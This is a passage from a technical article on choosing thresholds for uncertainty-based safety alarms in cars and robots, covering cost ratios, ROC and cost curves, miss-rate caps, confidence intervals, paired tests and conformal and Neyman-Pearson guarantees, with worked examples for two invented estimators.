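Dividing by $c_{\text{false}}$ expresses everything in units of one false alarm and leaves a single price, the cost ratio $r = c_{\text{miss}}/c_{\text{false}}$:

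$$E = \pi\,r\,(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}.$$

Two operating points cost the same when the extra catches of one exactly pay for its extra false alarms. Setting their costs equal gives the slope of the line that joins them:

$$\frac{\text{TPR}_2-\text{TPR}_1}{\text{FPR}_2-\text{FPR}_1} = \frac{(1-\pi)/\pi}{r}.$$

All points on a line with this slope have the same expected cost, and lines closer to the top left corner have lower expected cost. The best threshold is the point where a line with this slope, moved down from the top left corner, first touches the curve. In an example from Provost and Fawcett, negatives outnumber positives five to one. If both errors cost the same, the slope is 5, and the line touches the curve far to the left, where there are few false alarms. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, and the line touches the curve much further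 to the right.

The same reasoning applies to a single case. If the probability of danger is $p$, raising the alarm has a lower expected cost than not raising it when $p\,c_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}$, or equivalently when $p > 1/(1+r)$, where $r = c_{\text{miss}}/c_{\text{false}}$. At a cost ratio of 150, this threshold is about 0.66%. But the rule needs a calibrated probability, and most uncertainty scores aren't calibrated, so the threshold usually has to come from the ROC curve.

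### A and B at a cost ratio of 150

The invented estimators A and B show how much depends on the base rate. Suppose a miss costs as much as 150 false alarms. The table gives the point on each curve with the lowest expected cost per window, along with that cost in units of one false alarm. The last two columns give the costs of two alarms that need no estimator.

| Base rate | Slope | A: best FPR, cost | B: best FPR, cost | Never alarm | Always alarm |
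|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.7 | 1%, 0.100 | 1%, 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 20%, 0.573 | 20%, 0.498 | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 100%, 0.90 | 50%, 0.75 | 15.0 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the base rate is 0.1%, so 100,000 windows include 100 unsafe ones. Raising A's FPR from zero to 1% adds 999 false alarms and catches 40 unsafe windows, or about 25 false alarms per catch. This is worthwhile because a miss is 150 times as bad as a false alarm. Raising the FPR further to 5% adds 3,996 false alarms but only 20 catches, or about 200 per catch, which exceeds 150. A's threshold should therefore be set at an FPR of 1%, even though it then misses 60% of the unsafe windows.

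At a base rate of 1%, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% adds only about 20 false alarms per extra catch, because there are ten times as many unsafe windows. Raising it further to 20% adds 99 per extra catch and is still worthwhile. At a base rate of 10%, the best threshold for A flags every window, which requires no estimator.

A high cost ratio therefore doesn't by itself justify a low threshold. Misses are 150 times as bad as false alarms in every row, yet the best FPR ranges from 1% to 100%, because the rarity of unsafe states raises the best threshold while the cost of a miss lowers it. The choice depends only on the ratio of the two.

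The "never alarm" column shows that, at a base rate of 0.1%, B lowers the cost by only about 3% compared with having no alarm. If a miss cost less than 100 times as much as a false alarm, B would save nothing and would be better switched off. A study that compares estimators only with each other can't show this.

### What belongs in the two costs

The cost of a miss should be the loss that a timely alarm would have avoided, which is usually less than the full cost of the crash. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, define it as the cost of a missed case minus the cost of a detected one. Suppose a missed danger costs the same as 200 false alarms, and a detected danger still costs the same as 50 on average because the driver's response sometimes fails. The cost ratio should then be 150.

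The base rate, the FPR and the penalty for a false alarm must also refer to the same kind of case. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) includes a test of an alarm that predicts when a car's automation will disengage. With a threshold chosen to give false alarms in 5% of short intervals, the actual rate was 5.3% of intervals but 10.0% of the longer windows. Someone who set the penalty per window but used the 5.3% rate would underestimate the total penalty for false alarms by almost half. At a stricter setting, the alarm detected 33% of the disengagements, but only 20% at least one second ahead. If a warning of less than a second is no use, detections that late should count as misses.

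The harm a false alarm does depends mostly on how the system responds to it. A needless chime annoys the driver, but needless braking on a motorway can cause a crash. In October 2025, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, stepped up an investigation into emergency braking on Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022, after reports that the system had braked for no good reason. NHTSA counted 347 incidents, including 24 with a crash or fire and 13 with injuries. In another investigation, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, NHTSA (2026) recorded about 25,900 incidents and no crashes. These counts don't give crash rates, because people are more likely to report a needless stop if someone hits them, and the two investigations gathered reports differently. Still, they show that seemingly the same mistake can do much more harm in one system than in another.

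This kind of harm also limits the cost ratio. If one needless braking in 1,000 causes a crash as severe as those the alarm prevents, a miss can cost at most 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. This limit holds whatever value is placed on a life, because the same value appears in both costs.

When a miss and a false alarm cause different kinds of harm, the value assigned to a life does matter, and official values vary widely. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, cite $2.7 million per life for New Zealand and $12.5 million for the United States. They estimated the economic value of forecasts for five volcanoes, where a false alarm means closing a trail or evacuating people unnecessarily and a miss can mean dozens of deaths. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, they estimate that acting on the forecasts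 would have cut losses by about 90%, even with 40 false alarms for one eruption.

That result is encouraging for imperfect alarms, but it comes from one eruption and compares using the alarm with never acting. Ardid and colleagues also found that the running cost of using forecasts sometimes exceeded the cost of doing nothing, because most missed eruptions hurt nobody. A sensitive alarm can therefore seem like a waste of money for years before an event justifies the expense.

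### Alarms that people stop believing

The expected-cost formula assumes that somebody acts on every alarm. Whether people do depends partly on how often the alarm is right. Sameni writes the share of true alarms as

$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

For estimator A, at a base rate of 0.1% and an FPR of 1%, the fraction of alarms that are true is $0.0004/(0.0004+0.00999)$, or about 4%. If each window lasts ten seconds, the driver hears about one true alarm and 25 false ones every seven hours, even though this threshold minimizes the expected loss in the formula.

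At a base rate of 0.1%, an alarm that catches 40% of unsafe windows would need an FPR of 0.04% for half of its alarms to be true. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out this base-rate problem for cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, and added that experience with other technologies suggested drivers would dislike false warnings.

Experiments on how drivers respond to warnings have had mixed results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) asked people to spot hazards in short dashcam videos. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard. Three quick beeps half a second before it appeared made the 46 drivers respond about 400 milliseconds sooner, although the beeps were missing in a fifth of the trials. Beeps that started with the hazard or slightly after it also helped.

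In the second experiment, with 48 new drivers, half the videos had no hazard, so false alarms were possible. This time the beeps made no measurable difference, either for drivers whose beeps were right 50% of the time or for those whose beeps were right 80%, which is twenty times the share for A.

False alarms may not be the only reason the benefit disappeared. Hazards were also less frequent than in the first experiment, and drivers already found about 93% of them unaided, which left little room for improvement. Song and Wolfe cite simulator studies in which warnings with a false alarm rate above 20% still shortened braking times. One possible explanation is that the number of false alarms a driver has heard matters more than the percentage. Some of the studies in which drivers kept responding had eight or fewer false alarms per session, while this one had at least 20.

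Whether the driver can see a reason for the alarm probably matters too. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms, which seem random to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which respond to something the system considers hazardous but the driver doesn't. A warning about a car that turns out to be braking gently is an unnecessary alarm. Uncertainty alarms are at a disadvantage here because a network can be unsure about a road that looks ordinary to a person.

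Plenty of evidence from outside driving shows that people ignore or disable alarms that are usually wrong. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of patient monitors, 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerts found mainly negative effects. Much of this evidence is self-reported by staff, but some cases are on record. According to *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* (2024), three fishermen drowned off Scotland in 2016 after their boat flooded. The crew had turned off the flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them.

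If drivers distrust the alarm and act on only a share $h$ of true alarms, the TPR in the formula becomes $h\times\text{TPR}$. For A at a base rate of 0.1%, acting on half the true alarms raises the expected cost from 0.100 to 0.130. If drivers act on fewer than about one in six, the alarm is worse than none, assuming that an ignored false alarm is as annoying as any other. A looser threshold also brings more false alarms, which probably reduce trust and so lower $h$. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a study of aircraft cockpits, cites 1985 work by Robert Sorkin and David Woods showing that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only if the threshold is fairly high. When a human has to respond, the best threshold is therefore likely to be higher than the original formula gives. An automatic brake doesn't depend on the driver's trust, but its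 false alarms have a higher cost.

### Capping the miss rate

Many engineers would rather not price a death at all. They can instead choose the highest miss rate they will accept and then pick the threshold with the lowest FPR that meets it:

$$\text{minimise FPR subject to } 1-\text{TPR}\le\beta.$$

This suits harms that nobody can agree how to price. A regulator can write "misses no more than 10% of dangers" into a rule and test for it, whereas a cost ratio of 150 invites endless argument. The cap also protects against a mistake that is easy to make with expected cost, which is to inflate the price of false alarms until missing most dangers looks sensible. Luo and colleagues used a cap of this kind in their driver-warning system. (Showing that an alarm really meets its cap takes a good number of unsafe cases.)

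A cap on the miss rate implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody states it. With a cap of 10%, estimator A needs an FPR of 50% and B needs 37%. At a base rate of 0.1%, A's threshold is optimal only if a miss is between 2,000 and 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm. B's threshold implies a ratio of about 1,700. The same cap therefore implies a different weight for the same crash depending on the estimator, and users of a worse estimator have to accept more false alarms for each extra unsafe state it catches.

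The other weakness of a cap on the miss rate is that it ignores how rare unsafe windows are. It gives the same threshold whether one window in ten is unsafe on a road or one in a thousand. On the second road, with A, only about one alarm in 550 would be true, and a driver who hears an alarm in every other window will switch it off, which raises the actual miss rate to 100%.

Capping the probability of harm itself fixes this second problem. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) requires the probability that the whole system's decision costs more than $c$ to stay below $\alpha$, then derives what each component's uncertainty score must deliver. Its examples are a driving system and a detector of aircraft runway incursions. For a simple alarm, the equivalent is a cap on $\pi(1-\text{TPR})$, the share of all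 windows that contain a missed danger. If the limit is 5 in 10,000, the alarm must catch at least half of the dangers at a base rate of 0.1% and at least 95% at a base rate of 1%. Unlike the simpler cap, this one requires knowing the base rate.

Sometimes the limit comes from the people who handle the alarms. If remote operators can look at no more than a share $k$ of all windows, the threshold has to satisfy

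$$\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\le k.$$

On a ROC plot, the workload limit $k$ is a downward-sloping line, and Sameni takes the point where it crosses the curve as the best one. With $k$ at 2% and a base rate of 0.1%, estimator A would catch about 45% of unsafe states. A workload limit and a cap on misses can easily conflict. If they do, no threshold will satisfy both, and the answer is a better estimator or more operators.

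Minimizing expected cost is still the better method when the costs are roughly known, because it accounts for how rare unsafe states are and can show that an alarm isn't worth having. Its weakness is that it averages over everyone affected, so it treats one death as interchangeable with an equivalent number of needless warnings, even when the pedestrian who is hit never benefits from fewer warnings. A reasonable compromise is to set a cap on misses first, work out the cost ratio it implies, and reconsider the cap if that ratio is absurd.

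### Fixed rates in an object detector

Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, used fixed rates because they considered the costs too hard to define. Their system draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects in a camera image. It discards any box whose uncertainty score is above a threshold, to remove boxes that are mislabeled or badly placed.

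The positives on the ROC curve are false detections, so the TPR is the share of false detections that the system discards, and the FPR is the share of correct detections that it discards. When the system discards a correct detection, the car no longer accounts for a real object, so a false alarm that would be a nuisance in a warning system could be deadly here.

They read the threshold off the ROC curve after fixing either the FPR, for example at 5%, or the TPR, for example at 95%.

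Their score is a weighted sum of the entropy of the label and the uncertainty about the position of the box. Entropy comes from the ordinary output of the network. The position uncertainty has two parts, a noise estimate that the network learns to give for each box edge and the spread over ten dropout passes. With the FPR fixed at 5%, the shares of bad boxes discarded were:

| Driving images | Equal weights | Tuned weights |
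|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 68% | 72% |
| BDD100K | 32% | 38% |
| CODA (unusual scenes) | 41% | 46% |

Tuning gave the dropout spread a weight close to zero. Dropout made the detector about five times slower, and a version without it did almost as well. The 5% limit mattered more than the weights. Tightening it to 2% roughly halved the share of bad boxes the system caught.

Fixed rates don't show the base rate, which makes a great difference here. KITTI had about 2 bad boxes per 100 good ones. Among 1,000 good boxes and 20 bad ones, the threshold discards about 50 good boxes and 14 bad ones. This is worthwhile only if keeping a bad box does at least 3.5 times as much harm as losing an object, and for a car, losing the object seems more likely to be the worse error. On BDD100K, with about 31 bad boxes per 100 good ones, the same limit removes more than twice as many bad boxes as good ones.

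Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues require that discarding boxes not lower the detector's $F_1$ score. On KITTI, individual uncertainty scores met this requirement only when a box had to match the object very closely to count as correct, whereas on BDD100K they met it under much looser definitions. Even when the requirement is met, a badly placed box around a real pedestrian counts as a false detection, so removing it is scored as a success, although the car may be safer with that box than with none. The discard rates also look slightly better than they should, because they come from the same ROC curve that was used to set the thresholds.

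### Reporting a range of cost ratios

Nobody knows exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so it is more honest to give a range and check whether the choice changes within it. Provost and Fawcett give an example with five negatives for every positive, in which a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250. The slope therefore lies between 1/5 and 1/2. In their plot, lines with these slopes all touch the same classifier's curve, so the uncertainty affects only its threshold. If the slope could be anywhere from 1/2 to 3, any of three classifiers could be best.

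For A and B at a base rate of 0.1%, the full list is short:

| Cost ratio | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 25 | Never alarm |
| 25 to 200 | A at an FPR of 1% |
| 200 to 750 | A at an FPR of 5% |
| 750 to 1,665 | B at an FPR of 20% |
| 1,665 to 25,000 | B at an FPR of 50% |
| Above 25,000 | Always alarm |

Suppose the cost ratio of 150 was calculated using New Zealand's value of a life, and deaths make up almost all of the cost of a miss. Using the American value would raise the ratio to about 690. A would still be the better estimator, but its best FPR would rise from 1% to 5%. At a base rate of 1%, all the limits in the table are about ten times lower, and B is better once the ratio reaches about 74. Being unsure of the base rate by a factor of ten therefore matters as much as being unsure of the cost ratio by the same factor.

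Cost curves show all of this in one plot. Chris Drummond and Robert Holte developed them for situations in which both the costs and the base rate are unknown. As Holte (2006) explains in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, the two unknowns combine into one number between 0 and 1, which goes on the horizontal axis:

$$x=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)},\qquad y=x\,(1-\text{TPR})+(1-x)\,\text{FPR}.$$

The vertical axis is the expected cost, scaled so that an alarm that is wrong about every case has a cost of 1. Each threshold gives a straight line that starts at its FPR on the left edge and ends at its miss rate on the right edge. "Never alarm" is the rising diagonal and "always alarm" is the falling one. The lowest line at each $x$ is the best choice there. A has a lower expected cost than B below $x=0.43$ and a higher one above it. At a cost ratio of 150, the three base rates in the earlier table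 correspond to an $x$ of 0.13, 0.60 and 0.94, so A is better at the first and B at the other two.

Medical researchers more often use decision curves. These plot the net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives at their relative price:

$$\text{NB}=\pi\,\text{TPR}-\frac{1}{r}\,(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}.$$

The horizontal axis is $t=1/(1+r)$, the chance of danger at which an alarm just becomes worthwhile. Net benefit is easy to explain to people who dislike cost graphs. At a base rate of 0.1% and a cost ratio of $r=150$, A's best threshold has a net benefit of 33 per 100,000 windows, compared with 3 for B. A's result is as good as catching 33 of the 100 dangers with no false alarms.

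Millard and colleagues prove that a decision curve picks the same model as a matching type of cost curve at any given cost ratio. But they warn against adding up net benefit across different ratios, because that assumes only the cost of a false alarm changes. For a car that drives both in towns and on motorways, the cost of a miss would change too.

Standard decision-curve software uses $t$ itself as the threshold on the score, which makes sense only if the score is a calibrated probability. Given variances or entropies, the software will still draw a curve, but the curve will be meaningless. The analyst can either calibrate the scores first or plot the best net benefit that any threshold achieves at each ratio. Millard and colleagues recommend showing this upper limit next to the ordinary curve, because the gap between the two shows how much net benefit better calibration could add. The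 lowest line on a cost curve is also a best case, since it assumes that someone always finds the ideal threshold.

For rare dangers, a cost curve is usually easier to read than a decision curve. At a base rate of 0.1%, A or B is worth using at cost ratios from 25 to 25,000. On the horizontal axis of a decision curve, these ratios are squeezed against the left edge, between 0.004% and 3.8%. On a cost curve, they run from 0.02 to 0.96.

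## How many unsafe cases a comparison needs

The cost calculations treated the TPRs of A and B as exact, but each comes from only 100 unsafe windows, and another 100 would give somewhat different figures. Safe windows are usually plentiful, but how precisely a test measures the miss rate depends almost entirely on how many unsafe cases it includes.

### Intervals for the TPR

If the unsafe cases are independent, the number that an alarm catches follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The textbook 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but its width shrinks to zero when the alarm catches every case, as if five catches out of five proved that it never misses. The Wilson interval doesn't have this fault. For an alarm that catches a share $\hat p$ of $P$ unsafe cases, it is

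$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2P}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{P}+\left(\frac{z}{2P}\right)^2}}{1+\frac{z^2}{P}},\qquad z=1.96 .$$

At an FPR of 5%, A catches 60 of the 100 unsafe windows, which gives an interval of 50% to 69%. B catches 35, which gives 26% to 45%.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017), in *How to Learn a Model Checker*, used Wilson intervals for neural networks that predict whether a simulated system, such as a quadcopter, can reach an unsafe state within a set time. Their best networks had "false negative rates" between 0 and 0.07%, but they divided the misses by all states rather than by the unsafe ones. If 5% of the states were unsafe, a reported rate of 0.07% would mean that the network missed 1.4% of the unsafe states.

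The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for any sample size, whereas the Wilson interval can fall below 95% when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses exact intervals for this reason, although they are wider. For A's 60 catches the exact interval is 50% to 70%, so the choice hardly matters there, but it matters more for a claim that an alarm almost never misses.

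Both intervals require independent cases, but five windows from the same skid are not independent. If each event supplies $m$ windows whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, then $P$ windows provide about as much information as $P/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With 20 skids, five windows from each and a correlation of 0.8, the 100 unsafe windows are equivalent to about 24 independent ones. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), a study of software that silences false alarms in intensive care, has the same problem because one patient's record can contain many alarms.

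### What a test without misses proves

Suppose an alarm catches all $n$ unsafe cases in a test. If its true miss rate were $\beta$, the chance of this happening would be $(1-\beta)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below $\beta$, the test must be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\beta)}\approx\frac{3}{\beta}.$$

Showing a miss rate below 5% therefore takes 59 unsafe cases without a miss, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. If 0.1% of ten-second windows are unsafe, a car must drive about 160 hours to encounter 59 unsafe windows and about 830 hours to encounter 299.

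Each miss raises the number of unsafe cases needed to support the 5% claim, to 93 with one miss and 124 with two. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) lists upper limits on the miss rate at the lower confidence level of 90%. With 100 cases, the limit is 2.3% after no misses, 3.8% after one, 9.1% after five and 15.0% after ten.

The rule also assumes that the engineer chose the alarm and the number of cases before the test. Someone who tries ten alarms on the same 59 cases and reports the one without a miss has much weaker evidence. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of candidates, so each of the ten must pass at 99.5% confidence, which takes 104 unsafe cases without a miss. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this correction to filters that screen out attacks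 on language models, and approves no filter if none passes.

### Eleven failures on a physical robot

The November 2026 study by Ahmed and colleagues shows how little a small test can settle. They controlled a robot arm with a six-jointed hand using a version of the model $\pi_{0.5}$ trained further for each task. In one task, the robot had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. It failed in 11 of 19 attempts, always on the lid.

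Their monitor uses the control model's internal activity instead of an uncertainty score. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A fixed rule names each feature that reliably accompanies a recognisable event, such as the hand closing. The monitor computes a failure score from the recent activity of the named features and raises an alarm when the score stays above the threshold for three frames in a row.

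With only 19 attempts, they couldn't set any aside for testing, so they scored each attempt with a monitor trained on the other 18. The best version, which averages scores computed in three ways, had an AUC of 0.84, with a 95% interval of 0.64 to 1.00. It caught 8 of the 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, and raised one false alarm in the 8 successes.

With 11 failures and 8 successes, there are only 88 pairs of a failure and a success, so an AUC of 0.84 means that the failure scored higher in about 74 of them. The AUC's interval is wide enough to include both a weak monitor and a perfect one. The exact interval is 39% to 94% for the TPR and 0.3% to 53% for the FPR. Narrowing the AUC's interval to 0.05 either side would take roughly 13 times as many attempts.

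The figure of 0.84 is probably too high as well, because Ahmed and colleagues picked the best version by its results, although they decided which versions to try before fitting any of them. The other versions in their main table, including one that reads the full internal activity, had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.74, with intervals that include 0.5. In the second task, stacking cups, a different version had the highest AUC, 0.70 (0.49 to 0.90). It flagged 8 of 14 failures and 1 of 8 successes. It caught all six failures on the second cup and none of the four on the first, so its TPR depends heavily on which kind of failure is common.

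They also tested whether the number of attempts limits the monitor, using a design they wrote down beforehand. First, they drew random subsets of simulated OpenVLA runs with the same numbers of failures and successes as the robot tasks. Monitors trained on these small subsets still reached median AUCs of 0.86 to 1.00, compared with 0.70 and 0.60 for the same kind of monitor on the robot. Second, they retrained the robot monitors on 6, 10 or 14 attempts, and the AUC didn't rise with more attempts. They concluded that the monitor is limited by the short recordings of each failure, which are short because the operator stopped the robot so soon.

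The first result is good evidence that a monitor can learn from about 20 runs, although the simulated monitors kept features learned from far more data. The second result is weaker evidence because the AUC varied by about 0.1 between random draws, which could hide a modest improvement. Neither result shows how precisely 11 failures can measure a monitor's performance. More attempts would narrow the interval even if training on them didn't improve the monitor.

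Small numbers also weaken the evidence about alarms raised before the failure began, which comes from the OpenVLA simulations and not the physical robot. The monitor reading the full activity raised these early alarms in 29% to 38% of failed runs in two groups of tasks, compared with 7% to 21% for the named features. But two of the three groups had only 20 to 25 failed test runs each, so 21% of one of those groups is at most five alarms and 29% is at most seven.

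### Testing a difference on the same unsafe cases

Comparing two estimators case by case is more informative than comparing their separate confidence intervals, because many cases are easy for both or hard for both. McNemar's test uses only the unsafe cases that one alarm catches and the other misses. If the alarms are equally good, each of these cases is equally likely to have been caught by either one.

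| FPR | Both catch | Only A catches | Only B catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 35 | 10 | 30 |
| 20% | 67 | 8 | 13 | 12 |

At an FPR of 5%, the alarms disagree on 45 windows, and A is right on 35 of them. If the two were equally good at this FPR, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 4,000 comparisons, so this is clear evidence that A is better there. The 95% interval for its lead is 13 to 37 percentage points.

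At an FPR of 20%, A and B disagree on 21 unsafe windows, and B flags 13 of them. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 38% of the time. B could be anywhere from 4 points behind A to 14 points ahead, so the test doesn't show which is better. If B's true lead is 5 points and the alarms disagree this often, a test needs about 660 unsafe windows for an 80% chance of detecting it. Collecting that many would take more than 1,800 hours of driving at a base rate of 0.1%.

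With very few unsafe cases, even a perfect estimator can't convincingly outperform its rival. McNemar's test can't reach the usual 5% level with fewer than six disagreements, even if they all favor the same estimator. On the stove task, a rival that caught all 11 failures would catch only three that the robot monitor missed. If the two were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same one a quarter of the time.

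DeLong's test, from 1988, compares whole AUCs. For each unsafe case $i$, let $d_i$ be the share of safe cases that it outscores under A minus the same share under B. For each safe case $j$, let $e_j$ be the share of unsafe cases that outscore it under A minus the share under B. With $s_d^2$ and $s_e^2$ as the variances of these differences, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\text{AUC}_A-\text{AUC}_B}{\sqrt{s_d^2/P+s_e^2/N}} .$$

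A $z$ value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If the two AUCs come from different sets of cases, the test must be the unpaired version, as *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) explains. The test also assumes that $z$ follows a normal distribution, which *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) proves only for large samples, so a result from 11 failures and 8 successes would be doubtful.

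DeLong's test shows no significant difference in AUC between A and B. B's AUC is 0.012 higher, but the sampling errors from the unsafe windows alone are about 0.024 for A and 0.015 for B. Even if these errors were perfectly correlated, $z$ would be at most about 1.4 in size. Anyone relying only on this test would conclude that the estimators don't differ, even though their curves cross and A is clearly better at an FPR of 5%.

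### Resampling runs and resetting thresholds

McNemar's test treats the thresholds as given, but in a matched comparison they come from a limited sample of safe cases. Dowd, Blette and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis*, warn that a Wilson interval for the TPR at a fixed FPR ignores this second source of error. If $s$ is the slope of the ROC curve at the chosen FPR, the variance of the TPR is about

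$$\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{P}+s^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{N}.$$

The second term is small where the curve is flat and large where it is steep. With 1,000 safe windows, a threshold set for a 1% FPR depends on about ten of them, and the true FPR could easily be 0.7%. A's curve is steep there, so its TPR would then be 28% instead of 40%.

A bootstrap handles both sources of error by imitating a repetition of the whole test. Dowd and colleagues resample safe and unsafe cases separately and reset the threshold each time. To compare two estimators on driving or robot data, the procedure becomes:

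1. Draw whole safe runs and whole unsafe runs at random, with replacement, until there are as many of each as in the original test.
2. Reset both thresholds to give the chosen FPR on the safe runs just drawn.
3. Compute both TPRs on the unsafe runs just drawn, and record the difference.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Drawing whole runs keeps correlated frames together, and using the same draw for both estimators keeps the comparison paired. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) pairs draws this way for TPRs and uses DeLong's test for AUCs. Resetting the thresholds is right for deciding which method is better, but an analyst measuring the performance of an alarm already set to a fixed threshold in a car should keep that threshold.

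The bootstrap fails when a test contains no misses, because every resample then contains none either. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* points out that the upper limit is then zero, however few cases there were. The zero-miss rule is needed in that case. Resampling 11 failures also can't produce a kind of failure that isn't among them, so bootstrap intervals from very small tests tend to be too narrow.

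### Setting a threshold from a few known dangers

An interval describes an alarm after the test. Conformal prediction instead uses known cases to choose a threshold with a guarantee attached. Luo and colleagues used it to limit the miss rate of their driver-warning system and of a robot that grasps objects. Their method ranks each new case among $n$ known unsafe ones:

1. Score the $n$ known unsafe cases.
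2. Score the new case, and count the number $k$ of known cases that look more dangerous than it does. Break ties at random.
3. Compute $q=(k+1)/(n+1)$.
4. Raise the alarm if $q\le 1-\varepsilon$. Otherwise stay silent.

The alarm thus stays silent only if the new case looks safer than nearly all the known dangers. Suppose the new case is in fact unsafe and comes from the same source as the others. It is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands among the few that leave the alarm silent is at most

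$$\varepsilon+\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

To guarantee a miss rate of at most $\beta$ with $n$ unsafe cases, the engineer sets $\varepsilon=\beta-1/(1+n)$. This is positive only if $n$ exceeds $1/\beta-1$, which is 19 for a 5% limit. With fewer cases, the method always raises the alarm. With 30, it raises no alarm only when the new case looks safer than all 30, which happens for one unsafe case in 31, or 3.2%.

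Luo and colleagues also prove that having too few unsafe cases makes false alarms unavoidable. With $n$ unsafe cases, a warning system that uses only the ranking can't guarantee a miss rate of at most $\beta$ with an FPR below $1-(1+n)\beta$. For the 11 failures from the stove task, guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% would mean false alarms in at least 40% of successful attempts, however good the monitor is.

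For grasping, the score came from a neural network that predicts whether a grip will hold, and an unsafe case was a grasp that failed. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, a 5% limit on the miss rate gave a miss rate of 0.05 and an FPR of 0.11. A 10% limit gave 0.10 and 0.04. Replacing the score with random numbers kept the miss rate within the limit, but the FPR was between 0.90 and 0.95. The guarantee therefore doesn't measure an estimator's quality, which affects only the false alarms.

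The method uses only unsafe cases, so the guarantee holds whatever the base rate. Each new case must be exchangeable with the known ones, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new cases need not be independent of each other, so misses can come in clusters. Luo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to a driver who will face one such danger in a lifetime, but may matter to a company with a large fleet.

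The evidence offered that clustering is mild in practice is that the variance of the miss rate between random splits of a set of Lyft driving recordings was always below 0.003. But at a 4% limit on the miss rate, the variance was 0.0019, which is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, so some splits must have had miss rates well above the limit.

### Average and high-confidence guarantees

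Luo's guarantee is an average over all the sets of unsafe cases an engineer might collect. The engineer has only one set, which may give a poor threshold. With 30 known cases, the average miss rate is 3.2%, but the chance that the threshold's true miss rate exceeds 5% is $0.95^{30}$, or 21%. Collecting more cases doesn't remove this problem, because the rule then relaxes the threshold until the average is close to 5% again. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives an example for the FPR with 5,000 control cases. A threshold at the highest control score has an average FPR of 0.02%, but the true FPR is at or below 0.02% for only 63% of the control sets one might draw.

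Neyman–Pearson classification gives the stronger guarantee. It seeks the lowest rate of the less serious error while keeping the more serious one below a limit with high probability. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed how to do this with any score. For an alarm, the engineer sorts the scores of $n$ unsafe cases that played no part in training and puts the threshold at the $m$-th lowest. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds $\beta$ is then at most

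$$\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\binom{n}{j}\beta^j(1-\beta)^{n-j}.$$

The engineer picks the largest $m$ for which this is below the permitted risk $\delta$, usually 5%. If even $m=1$ fails, no threshold qualifies. For $m=1$ the sum is just $(1-\beta)^n$, so the minimum is again 59 unsafe cases for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. (A 10% limit needs 29 cases, and a 5% limit at 90% confidence needs 45. The paper swaps these two figures.)

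The next table compares the two kinds of guarantee for a 5% limit. The second and last columns show how many known unsafe cases may fall below the threshold.

| Unsafe cases | Average guarantee | Chance that its true miss rate exceeds 5% | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 21% | no threshold qualifies |
| 100 | 4 | 44% | 1 |
| 300 | 14 | 46% | 8 |

Tong and colleagues found the same in a simulation with 1,000 artificial data sets. When they set each threshold so that the error rate in the sample was at most 5%, only about half the thresholds had a true error rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

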